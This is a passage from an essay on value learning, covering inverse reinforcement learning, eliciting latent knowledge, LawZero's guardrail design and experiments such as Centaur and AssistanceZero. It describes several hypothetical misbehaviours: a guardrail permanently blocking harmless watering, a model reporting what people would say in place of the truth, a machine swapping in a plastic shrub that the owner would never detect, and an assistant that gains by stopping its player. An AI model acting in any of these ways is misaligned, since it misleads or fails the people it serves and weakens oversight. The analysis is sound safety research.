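Rival scientific theories can also fit every observation. Suppose 40 percent of shrubs have both leaf spots and wilting, 40 percent have neither, 10 percent have only spots and 10 percent have only wilting. These figures can fit either a theory that spots cause wilting or a theory that wilting causes spots, and looking at more shrubs won't show which is right. The gardener can find out by removing the spots, if that is possible. The share of wilting shrubs should then drop from 50 to 20 percent if spots cause wilting, and stay at 50 percent if wilting causes spots.

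An AI system can't always tell from a person's choices whether she is biased. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results, while an AI system sees only her choices. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but she mistakes half of its failures for successes. She then chooses as an unbiased user would if the option succeeded 75 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' choices have the same probabilities, so however long the system watches, its odds between them stay at the prior odds.

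Suppose the system can also intervene by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about an option she trusts, keeps choosing it. If her confidence in the option is high enough at the start, a finite number of forced failures reduces the system's chance of error to any chosen level. The method can't identify someone who merely overlooks some successes, because she sees forced failures as anyone else does.

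This looks like ordinary science, where some hypotheses can be told apart only by an experiment and others need a different experiment. But Biechy and colleagues assume throughout that the user wants successes. A user who wanted failures and was exactly wrong about how to get them would react to the intervention in the same way.

Putting the three women in new situations can't separate them without an assumption about which actions are mistakes, because they act identically in every situation. Questioning them has the same limitation. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers a robot that learns from demonstrations in which the person pays no attention to some feature of the task. Any weight on that feature then fits the data equally well, so the robot asks for an explanation. This is a sensible remedy as long as the person's explanations tend to be true, but the perfectly mistaken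 woman's explanations would be as wrong as her actions.

Brain data can reveal more than behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a poker player named Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, because she is trying to seduce him, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her call is consistent with both explanations. Somebody who could read the algorithm in her head might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or bad. But they would have to know which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning, and that part isn't labelled in the brain.

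A brain scan might expose the rule-follower in the garden, since nothing in her head would compare the outcomes of her actions. The other two women are harder to tell apart. Suppose neuroscientists find a signal in one woman's brain that takes some value for each option, and she always picks the option with the highest value. They could interpret the signal as how much she wants each option, or as how much she wants to avoid it, if her brain always chooses wrongly. Both interpretations fit every recording. Her delight when the shrub flowers would support the first interpretation only if people tend to delight in getting what they want, which is another assumption about how people show their wishes.

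The leaf spots are a different kind of case, because the two theories predict different results when the gardener removes the spots. But no possible event could distinguish the competent woman from the perfectly mistaken one. Similarly, in Newtonian mechanics, no experiment can distinguish a universe at rest from the same universe drifting at a constant speed. Physicists can, without losing anything, say that there is no fact about the drift. The machine can't dismiss the woman's wish so easily, because it has to decide whether to dig.

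A defender of the reduction can reply that the perfectly mistaken woman is not a real possibility. On this view, wanting something partly means tending to act in ways that bring it about, so a woman whose every action favours the shrub wants the shrub. This seems right about the extreme case but helps less with milder ones. Suppose another gardener says every spring that she will prune the hedge, and never does. She may want it pruned and procrastinate, or she may just like to think of herself as someone who prunes hedges. The meaning of "want" doesn't settle which is true, and it is not clear that any measurement would.

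The reduction therefore needs a rule for identifying a wish in each theory of the world, though it seemed able to do without one. The machine needs the rule to add up the probabilities of the theories that contain the wish. It can use data about her behaviour to work out which theories are probable, but the data can't supply the rule.

### Learning what counts as a mistake

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Since their theorem also applies to human observers, they conclude that people must share assumptions about wishes and mistakes that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*.

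A learner could perhaps acquire these assumptions from people. Conversation and literature are full of remarks such as "I forgot", "he panicked" and "she regretted it". A machine can predict whether most people would call a missed watering a slip, then check by asking them. If it can learn such judgments in general, its designers don't need to list every human bias. They need only assume that the actions people would call mistakes usually are mistakes.

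This is the best reply available, and it makes the problem much smaller. But it still relies on that one assumption, and LawZero's contextualization shows where. The sentence "she dug up the shrub by mistake" becomes "this source said that she dug up the shrub by mistake", and the Predictor has to infer whether it was a mistake. It could learn more about what people say from more text of the same kind, but to conclude anything about her mistakes, it needs a prior that connects such statements to the truth.

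People's judgments also vary more than the reply suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The machine would have to decide whose judgments to use, and from what point in time.

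Existing systems mostly rely on assumptions that their designers supply. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people with imperfect memories who had to remember an object and then walk to the matching end of a maze. Their method estimated how forgetful each person was from fewer than 100 steps. This worked because they had specified in advance that any odd behaviour came from memory loss, and what form the loss took. De Peuter and Kaski also specified the possible biases in advance. They cite a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about her reward than an unbiased person's, if the observer models the bias correctly.

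Learning the planner itself is harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and co-authors tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so it matters how much a small error in the planner distorts the inferred reward. They describe experiments by Chan and co-authors in which wrong planners led to large errors and better planners reduced them. This suggests that a roughly correct planner could often be enough.

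### A guardrail and theories that never separate

A system that only checks for harm still has to assign probabilities to the three women. Suppose a guardrail gives the competent woman a probability of 0.5, the perfectly mistaken one 0.2 and the rule-follower 0.3, and measures harm relative to leaving the shrub alone. Digging it up would harm the competent woman, so the probability of harm is 0.5. Watering it would harm the perfectly mistaken woman, who wants it dead, so the probability of harm is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail blocks both actions.

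Blocking both would be reasonable for a day or two while evidence comes in, but evidence about her behaviour never changes these probabilities. After she had asked for her shrub to be watered for ten years, the guardrail would still be stopping a gardener from watering it. Judging each action by the most cautious credible theory, as the harm bound does, would make matters worse, because the theory that she is perfectly mistaken would always remain credible.

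The prior therefore determines the outcome. If a simplicity prior favoured the competent woman by 32 to 1 and the designers had somehow excluded the rule-follower, the probability that watering does harm would be 1/33, about 3 percent. A guardrail with a 5 percent threshold would allow the watering, and one with a 1 percent threshold would block it permanently.

Including the rule-follower could make the guardrail too permissive, the opposite of the excessive caution that comes from giving weight to strange objectives. If harm means frustrating a wish, nothing can harm her, because she has no wishes. With a prior that favours her by 2⁹⁰, the guardrail would estimate almost no risk from digging up the shrub, or from damaging anything else that people care about.

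LawZero's design avoids part of the problem because its designers describe harm in ordinary language, without first inferring anyone's reward function. Poison would kill any of the three women, so a guardrail that checks for deaths doesn't need to know which of them it is protecting. The same approach covers many of the disasters that worry Bengio and his colleagues.

It doesn't cover the shrub, whose loss is harmful only if she wants to keep it. The designers could define harm as anything she would complain about, and the Predictor can learn to forecast her complaints from records of past ones. They would then be assuming that her complaints are a fair guide to what is bad for her. The designers of an assistance game make a similar assumption when they write down how a person with objective θ behaves.

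## Which variable in a learned model stands for what people want

Even if the designers have a sound account of how people turn wishes into actions, so that enough data would show what the woman with the garden wants, a machine could learn to predict her actions very well without any part of its model standing for her wish. Designers can label a variable "what she wants", but training sets that variable to whatever improves the predictions, so good predictions don't show that it stands for what they intended.

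### Cold drinks without the weather

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, makes this argument in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. He begins with a straight line fitted to data that lie on a curve. If the true relationship is y = x² and the data run evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If they run from 2 to 3, the best line has a slope of 5. More data from either range won't bring the two slopes closer, because the true relationship isn't a straight line. Steinhardt calls a model *mis-specified* if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. In that case, it is unclear what the "correct" slope would mean.

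Unlike the slope, a customer's tastes may be a matter of fact however bad the model is. Steinhardt gives the example of a model of which drinks people buy, with their utility as the latent variable and no data on temperature. Suppose half the days are warm, and customers choose a cold drink over a hot one 90 percent of the time on warm days and 10 percent of the time on cool days. Overall, they choose cold drinks half the time, so under the usual noise rule the model has to give hot and cold drinks equal value. It predicts the overall share of cold drinks exactly, but its "utility" variable implies that customers are indifferent, when no customer is indifferent on any day.

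Suppose the shop also records who wears sunglasses, and 80 percent of customers do on warm days but only 20 percent on cool ones. Among people in sunglasses, 74 percent buy a cold drink, so the model infers that they like cold drinks more than other people do. This improves its predictions, which could stay good at that shop for years. At a ski resort, where everyone wears sunglasses in freezing weather, the model would predict that 74 percent of customers buy a cold drink, but only 10 percent would.

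Economists have run into the same difficulty. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, consider models that the data constrain in more ways than there are unknowns to fit. They regard such models as normally mis-specified. When a model is mis-specified, two methods of fitting it estimate different quantities under the same name.

Steinhardt proposes that a value for the latent variable should count as good only if it predicts what would happen in many situations besides the familiar ones, including situations that somebody brings about deliberately. The sunglasses theory would fail this test at the ski resort. The model would have to correctly represent any feature of a customer's utility that would lead to a particular choice in some possible situation. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes most of the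 situations that could have happened.

A commenter on the post objected that a capable learner wouldn't keep using a straight line. It would consider curves, notice that one fits better and keep changing models until it found a well-specified one. Scientist AI is meant to be such a learner, since its theories can be programs of any length and Bengio and colleagues require at least one of them to be correct.

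This answers the complaint about bad predictions, but it may make the variable harder to find. Another commenter wondered whether a perfectly accurate model of a person would have to include every neuron in her brain. Such a model would predict what she drinks in any weather, but it might have no variable labelled "utility", so somebody would still have to identify which pattern among the neurons was her taste for cold drinks.

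### Small errors about the person

Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to inverse reinforcement learning, where the latent variable is a person's reward function. They show that a model can misjudge a person's wishes because it is wrong about something else. Suppose a man walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes he knew the opening hours, it infers that he wanted a walk. Similarly, somebody who keeps forgetting her password and resetting it may seem to enjoy resetting passwords.

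They also simulate a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that she chooses rationally apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task. A second model, which allows that she may give too much weight to the present, never reaches that conclusion.

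Their most worrying example involves someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to what she does on each boring day and 0.01 to what she does on the last. A rival model has the right goal but is uncertain about her schedule, so it gives 0.94 to what she does each day. Multiplying the daily probabilities makes her behaviour over the 100 days about 1.8 times as likely under the first model, so the evidence slightly favours it even though the second is much closer to the truth about her.

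### Values inside a person's own model

Besides finding a variable for the wish, we also have to work out what the wish is about. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised this issue in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI that shows him snapshots of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one of these worlds, there is a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The snapshots don't show it, so he ranks that world about the same as one without the genocide, though he would much prefer the world without it.

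*The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a short restatement of the argument, concludes that an AI trained on such rankings would optimize people's estimates of what they value and give no weight to hidden suffering. Wentworth cares whether people are being killed, which he models as a hidden cause of what he sees. Likewise, the woman with the garden may want her shrub to live even if she moves abroad and never sees it again. Sending her a convincing photograph every spring wouldn't give her what she wants.

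This defines her values in terms of her own model of the world, and the machine's model may be built differently. Her model has a single quantity for the shrub's health, while the machine's might track the fungus in each root and the flow of water through each stem, without any variable for health. The designers need a rule that translates one model into the other. Most reasonable rules will give the same answer for a thriving shrub or a dead one, but they may give different answers when the fungus has destroyed half the roots and the leaves are still green.

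Sometimes nothing in the machine's model corresponds to what a person values. Suppose a woman wants to keep "the shrub my grandmother planted", but a previous gardener replaced it thirty years ago without telling anyone. The machine may know this from an old invoice. If it acts on her beliefs, it will protect the replacement for a false reason. If it acts on its own beliefs, there is no such shrub to protect. A more accurate model of the garden wouldn't settle what the machine should do, and she might not know either until she heard the news.

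*Natural Latents* addresses part of the mathematical problem. It considers two Bayesian agents who make the same predictions about everything they can observe but explain it with different latent variables, and looks for conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are functions of the other's. A positive result would help with the shrub's health, but it would not directly cover a woman and a machine whose predictions differ because the machine knows far more about fungi.

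Translation is an ordinary scientific problem, as a defender of the reduction can fairly point out. A gardener and a botanist, for example, describe the same plant in different terms. But the gardener's wish requires two translations. The machine has to find the part of its model that stands for her wish, then work out which things in the model the wish is about. The statement "the shrub is diseased" requires only the second, and a laboratory can check the result.

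### What the model holds and what it answers

A system trained on most of what people have written can use the word "want" correctly, so perhaps it can find the right variable and report its value when asked. But the system may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting that information out *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) in a 2021 report.

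Suppose a system learns to predict the video from a camera in the garden. One night the shrub dies, and a neighbour replaces it with a good plastic copy. The system has seen the neighbour's van and predicts, correctly, that the "shrub" won't drop its leaves in autumn. Its designers want it to answer questions too, so they train it on questions that people have already answered by watching the video. There are at least two ways to do well at this:

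- translate its own internal state into an answer;
- predict what a person watching the video would say.

A system that translates what the model knows and a system that predicts what people would say give the same answers whenever people are right, so a training set of correct answers can't distinguish them. If people mistake a plastic shrub for a real one, the first system will say it isn't alive and the second will say it is. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about Scientist AI, Bengio attributes the underlying difficulty to missing examples. Engineers can usually question a model only about the kinds of variable for which it has seen examples, and by definition they have no examples of the values of hidden variables.

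They could reduce the difficulty for the shrub by pulling up some plants and checking, but they can't check her wish that way. Every training example of "she wants the shrub kept" is based on something she said or did, so a system that learned to report what she would say might pass every test they could give it.

Rohin Shah thinks assistance games are a pretty great framework, but he sees a related problem as the main reason not to rely on them if advanced AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. In that case, training searches for a program that scores well, and that program does the reasoning. To get the safety that assistance games are meant to provide, the program itself would have to track its uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by watching them. But training constrains only the program's behavior on the training inputs. Many programs would behave the same way on those inputs,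 and only some of them would reason about people's wants as the designers intended.

His point weakens the practical case for the reduction. An engineer can write θ into the equations of an assistance game and train a network to play it well, yet the network may contain nothing that works like θ. A network trained to predict the world may also represent people without anything that works like θ.

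### Sentences as variables

LawZero's design, which Bengio and colleagues set out in July 2026, gives the hidden variables names in ordinary language from the start. Each statement that describes a definite property of the world names a variable that is either true or false. "Red is the best color" doesn't qualify, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" does. By the same standard, "she wants the shrub kept" names a variable, and people can ask for its probability in those words.

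Bengio explains that a variable here gets its meaning from a piece of text rather than from labelled examples, as in an older kind of model. He expects the system to generalize to statements it has never seen, as language models already do, because new sentences are made of familiar parts.

The contextualization step then sorts the training data into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a source said something, with the place and date. The step treats anything doubtful as a communication act. The 2026 paper does this with the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, so the Predictor can give the claim a negligible probability.

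In the garden, a moisture sensor reading would be a factual observation. If the woman tells her neighbour, who gave her the shrub, that she wants to keep it, the record will state that she told him so on that date. "She wants the shrub kept" never appears as a factual observation, because nobody can measure what she wants.

Left at that, the Predictor could become very good at predicting what people say and learn nothing about whether it is true. LawZero therefore adds a component called the *Explainer*, which proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. When the record is that somebody claimed X, the Explainer must propose "X is true", and it can add other explanations, such as that the speaker was being polite. The Predictor must give each statement a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the statements help explain the data. The Predictor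 therefore gets practice with factual statements even on subjects where all its data are things people said.

Suppose the Predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 that she wants the shrub kept. If she does, she will tell the neighbour so with probability 0.95. If she doesn't, she will still say it with probability 0.6, to spare his feelings. Later she says the same thing to a gardener, who has no feelings about the shrub. The probability that she would say this to him is 0.9 if she wants the shrub kept and 0.1 if she doesn't.

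| Statement | After she tells the neighbour | After she also tells the gardener |
|---|---|---|
| She said to the neighbour that she wants it kept | 1 | 1 |
| She would say so to him again | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| She wants it kept | 0.61 | 0.93 |

After the conversation with the neighbour, the three statements have clearly different probabilities, and a Predictor that confused them would make an obvious mistake. After she has spoken frankly to the gardener, the last two are almost equally probable. Cases like the second can't show which of those two statements the Predictor's variable tracks.

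### What fixes the meaning

Naming a variable "she wants the shrub kept" doesn't make it mean that, as Steinhardt argues. LawZero's reply is *semantic anchoring*, the idea that a statement gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and what many people have said at different times.

The statement "she would tell the neighbour she wants it kept" explains only what she said to him, while "she wants the shrub kept" also explains her watering it at dawn, the fungicide receipt and the bench. Bengio and colleagues argue that a variable with some other hidden meaning would need a longer description to fit the same data, so learning should favour the intended meaning. They also argue that facts usually help cause what people say, because people's beliefs, and so their claims, are mostly caused by how the world is.

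This is a good reason to expect that the Predictor won't confuse her wish with a polite remark. It gives less reason to expect that the Predictor won't confuse her wish with a closer alternative, such as "she would say she wants it kept if someone she trusted asked her", which also fits the watering and the bench. Most of the Predictor's data consist of what people say, so it needs a detailed model of that anyway, and a variable of this kind might need hardly any extra description.

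Steinhardt and Evans use the history of language modeling as a reason to doubt that a model with the right account of someone's goals will win in the end by making finer predictions. Linguists had similar hopes for language models that represented the tree structure of sentences, but simpler models that looked only at the preceding words predicted text better. The example predates today's language models, which may have learned much of that structure without being told to. Even if they have, it isn't labeled inside them, so nobody can find it just by reading labels.

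### What LawZero has proved

The July 2026 paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow deductively from its definitions and requirements. It labels the rest as claims, arguments and assumptions, so it is fairly easy to see which category the woman's wish belongs to.

One proposition shows that, with enough training, the Predictor will almost never give a confident answer to a question whose answer is uncertain under the true posterior. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people put to it. Another proposition shows that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's verdicts of "true", "false" and "unknown" approach those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner on statements whose truth someone could deduce from the observed data.

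The second proposition does not cover her wish. Bengio and colleagues count agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability. They make a weaker claim for such cases. "The posterior probability that she wants the shrub kept is between 0.6 and 0.7" is a mathematical statement, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true. A system with enough computing power could therefore judge that statement correctly even if nothing ever established whether she wants the shrub kept.

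That would make the Predictor accurate about the posterior of a variable. Whether that variable stands for her wish depends on two assumptions, which the researchers support with informal arguments. The first is that facts about the world, not just facts about who said what, will be central to the theories that come to dominate the posterior. The second is that a trained Predictor will give some weight to the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out.

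Bengio and his co-authors want engineers to test both assumptions in any real system. They suggest checking whether the Predictor distinguishes "X" from "someone said X", whether its answers survive paraphrase and translation, and whether it notices contradictions. These tests could catch a Predictor that gave the same probability to all three statements about the neighbour. A finer test of wishes would need Steinhardt's standard. For example, testers could wait until the neighbour moves away and see whether she still looks after the shrub. Even then, they would be assuming something about how people act on their wishes.

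The paper describes ELK as only partly solved, because a network might hold beliefs that it can't put into words. Bengio says the same in his talk. He argues that, at worst, a system trained in this way may know something and answer "unknown", but that with enough data and computing power people can trust its confident answers. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said the meaning of the hidden variables might drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but he can't completely rule it out. He proposes comparing the meanings with those of a normal language model. This would catch gross errors, but it seems less likely to settle whether a variable means "X is true" or "people would say that X is true", since a normal language model learned from what people say.

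LawZero's safety theorem doesn't require every meaning to be right, because a disaster would take coordinated errors rather than isolated misreadings or wrong predictions. The guardrail's caution about ambiguous wording adds some protection.

An assistance-game machine built on the same Predictor would have much less protection, because it would choose its actions by the value of the variable. If the variable tracked what the woman would say, the machine would tend a shrub she dislikes as long as she was polite about it. It would also have a reason to replace a dead shrub with a plastic one if she would never find out.

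## What experiments show about predicting people and helping them

A Predictor trained on years of records might forecast the woman's next move in the garden better than her friends could. Several recent experiments bear on whether it would then contain information about what she wants in a form that another machine could use, and whether a machine that can already predict her would work better if it also kept explicit probabilities over her wishes. In most of these experiments, though, the experimenters chose the objective themselves.

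### Ten million choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) transcribed 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, into plain language. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and scored it only on the words that recorded a participant's response.

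The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 56 percent for Llama without the extra training and about 57 percent for the specialized models that psychologists had written for individual tasks. These percentages are converted from the reported log scores. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also stayed ahead on a familiar task with a new story, in which people hunted for treasure by magic carpet instead of by spaceship.

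But many of these tasks leave little doubt about the objective. In a *bandit* task, for example, a participant repeatedly chooses between options that pay out with different probabilities, and the experimenter has already decided that payouts are good. Centaur can learn how people explore and make mistakes in such tasks without working out what they want.

Binz and colleagues also found that the extra training brought Centaur's internal states closer to the brain activity of people doing one of the tasks, although they hadn't trained it on brain data. This suggests that it learned more than surface habits. But a match with brain activity doesn't show which part of the model, or of the brain, represents a wish. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about inferring a shared mechanism from replicated behaviour, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) more bluntly describes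 Centaur as a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition".

### Predicting one choice and making all of them

A model can score well at prediction just because people tend to repeat themselves. Suppose a man plays a bandit task for 100 rounds. Option A pays out 80 percent of the time and option B 20 percent, and after round 50 the two swap. He picks A for 55 rounds, notices that something has changed, and picks B for the rest. The rule "he will do what he did last time" correctly predicts 98 of his last 99 choices. But the rule doesn't take into account that he wants payouts, and if it were used to play the game, starting with A, it would pick A every round, even after the swap.

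Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a rule like this to explain why they also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In the task with the swap, Centaur predicted the next choice better than plain Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning program, so the comparison is with an idealized player.

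In another test, people explored more when they had six choices left than when they had one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialized model did, but when it made the choices itself, it didn't explore more with six left. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialized model was better at both predicting people and behaving like them.

Binz and his co-authors had run Centaur alone on the same exploration task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Its average reward was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and it sought out uncertain options about as much as they did. The two results are hard to compare because they are based on different summaries of behaviour, and a model can match people's average reward even if its choices don't respond to the number of rounds left.

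I think the failures matter more than the prediction scores for a machine that is supposed to help people. Someone who wants payouts gives up on an option when it stops paying. A model that represented this goal in a usable form should do the same when it plays in the person's place. These tests can't rule out that Centaur represents the goal somewhere but fails to act on it.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a suspicion that, in its strongest form, holds that a person's past choices already contain all the available information about their next one. If so, a model could match Centaur's accuracy by learning the person's habits, while ignoring the instructions, options and payoffs and learning nothing about what the habits were for.

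Centaur seems more trustworthy close to its training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate participants in a decision task that extends one it had trained on, and the resulting theories could generalize to human participants. The task gave no feedback and each trial was independent, so participants didn't have to adapt. The researchers still recommend using human participants for tasks further from the training data.

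There is better evidence that such a model can pick up something about an individual. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) predicts someone's behaviour in one task from a transcript of the same person's behaviour in another. The predictions got worse when the model was given a different participant's transcript or none at all, so it uses something specific to the person that carries over between tasks. That could be an objective, such as a preference for safe options, but it could also be skill or a habit of pressing the left-hand button, and we can't tell which from prediction scores.

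### A house the assistant can't see

In the *AssistanceZero* experiment, the objective is explicit from the start. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of Minecraft with 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air. The player sees a transparent blueprint of the house she has to build, but the assistant sees only the blocks and her actions. Every correct change to a block earns the pair a point, and every wrong one loses them a point. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked, and the test houses are different from the training ones. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

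No computer can list that many hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule to each one, so the assistant uses a neural network that takes in the history of the game and estimates, for each position, the probability of every kind of block. Another part of the network predicts the player's next action. The assistant then plans with tree search, a technique also used in chess and Go programs. It simulates placing a block, samples the player's likely response, and scores the result by averaging over the houses it considers possible. If it estimates a 70 percent chance that a position should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 points on average. At 40 percent, the same move is worth −0.2, so waiting is better.

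The network learned to do this in practice games with a simulated player. Training rewarded it for assigning high probability to the true house. The experimenters could supply that label because they had drawn the house from their dataset, but nobody could supply one for the woman and her shrub.

PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, did badly on the same task. Its best version built about 7 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27 percent and cut the simulated player's work from 200 actions to 158. Laidlaw and his co-authors think PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the player was building and how to help her from one noisy score. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO was also scored only on the assistant's own blocks, which they warn could give an assistant a reason to stop the player from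 building.

### Simulated builders and real ones

The assistant needs a practice partner that behaves like a real player. The researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight simulated players with the real ones. The table shows three of the simulated players. Prediction error is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what people did while building alone.

| Player | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
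|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitator | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitator that also plans | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The imitator predicts the next action best, but when it plays on its own it falls well behind real players, apparently because its small errors pile up. Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and play in Centaur. Planning towards the blueprint makes the next-action predictions slightly worse, but it brings the pace of building close to that of real people. The benefit of pursuing a goal showed up in the finished house, and a test of next-action accuracy alone would not have shown it.

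Assistants that practised with near-optimal builders did worst when paired with other simulated players. One of those builders approximated the usual noise rule, in which people mostly choose the better action. This is some evidence that a wrong model of how people choose actions makes an assistant less helpful, even when it can learn from the true goals.

### Does a good predictor make a good helper?

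Laidlaw and his colleagues also tested an assistant that relied only on prediction. They trained a network on 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the player's next action, without showing the network the blueprint. The assistant acted when it was confident about what the player would do, much as autocomplete finishes a programmer's line. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy on recordings of an experienced human helper. All the assistants in the table worked with the simulated player that imitates and plans.

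| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Next-action predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Predictor fine-tuned on a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

An assistant that predicted the player's next move and made it for her saved her about five actions, while AssistanceZero saved her about 65. The first assistant mostly does what she was about to do anyway, but AssistanceZero can finish the roof while she works on another part of the house.

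This is good evidence that a predictor of someone's actions isn't automatically a good helper, though the researchers didn't try to extract a goal from the predictor. It is weaker evidence for the value of uncertainty about the goal, because AssistanceZero also used planning, practiced with a partner and learned from the true houses. A cleaner test would compare it with a version that has the same network but treats the most probable house as certain.

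In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned predictor, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The researchers didn't tell them which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the predictor an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Although the sample was small, the difference between the two AI helpers' ratings was large.

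Each participant got a random house from the test set, with a blueprint that stayed the same throughout. The study therefore shows that a machine can infer an objective that an experimenter has given someone. It can't show that people who build for themselves have such a definite θ, and psychologists have found that some preferences shift with how people are asked about them. Under the researchers' plan for applying the method to chatbots, the designers would again set the goals. One language model would play a user with a task from a curated list, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it.

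In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the assistant knew the user's goal but not how forgetful the user was. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful directly which way to go. Estimating something hidden in a person's mind can evidently guide useful help, but here the estimate was of memory rather than goals, and the users were simulated.

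### A guardrail that trusts its best guess

The exploding-device experiment by Bengio and colleagues comes closer to isolating the value of uncertainty. Its cautious guardrail considers a set of credible theories, and a larger α makes the set smaller. When α is above 1/2, only the most probable theory is left, because the second-ranked theory can never have more than half of the top two theories' combined probability.

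A guardrail with α close to 1 therefore relies on its best guess without accounting for uncertainty, which probably explains why explosions were so frequent at that setting. A guardrail that averaged over the whole posterior had no explosions when the threshold was strict enough, but it also failed often with a looser one. It generally earned less than a guardrail that was given the true theory.

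The researchers also checked how often the committee's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. With larger values of α, this happened far more often than their theorem guarantees, but with 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. For options with a true 50 percent chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Its overestimates were mostly for less dangerous options, where they matter less.

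If human objectives are just another unknown in an AI system's model of the world, the benefit of considering several theories at once should extend to theories about what a person wants. The experiment can't confirm this because it doesn't involve a person.

### Testing contextualized training

LawZero's 2026 paper describes a possible experiment on contextualization but reports no result. The Predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, because it should learn only from contextualized data. But Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing model on such data with LawZero's training objective could provide evidence about the method's safety and accuracy.

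Researchers can already test whether ordinary language models give consistent probabilities, which is one of the properties LawZero wants to train. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the woman wants to keep her shrub, 0.9 that she will be upset to find it gone if she does want it, and 0.05 that she will be upset if she doesn't. Then the probability that she will be upset to find it gone must be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. If the model answers 0.5 when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent. LawZero's training objective penalizes such inconsistencies.

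*Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a test of this property in frontier models that have had no such training. The prompt never mentions the hidden variable, so the model has to infer it from the evidence. Earlier work gives reason to expect poor results, because it found that language models' probabilities violate even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

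A model that passed would be easier to use in a guardrail, because its answers wouldn't depend on how it reached them. But it could be consistent about the wrong variable. Even if its 0.8 were really the probability that she would say she wants the shrub, the sum could still come out at 0.73.

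## Whether claims about what is good can be true or false in a world model

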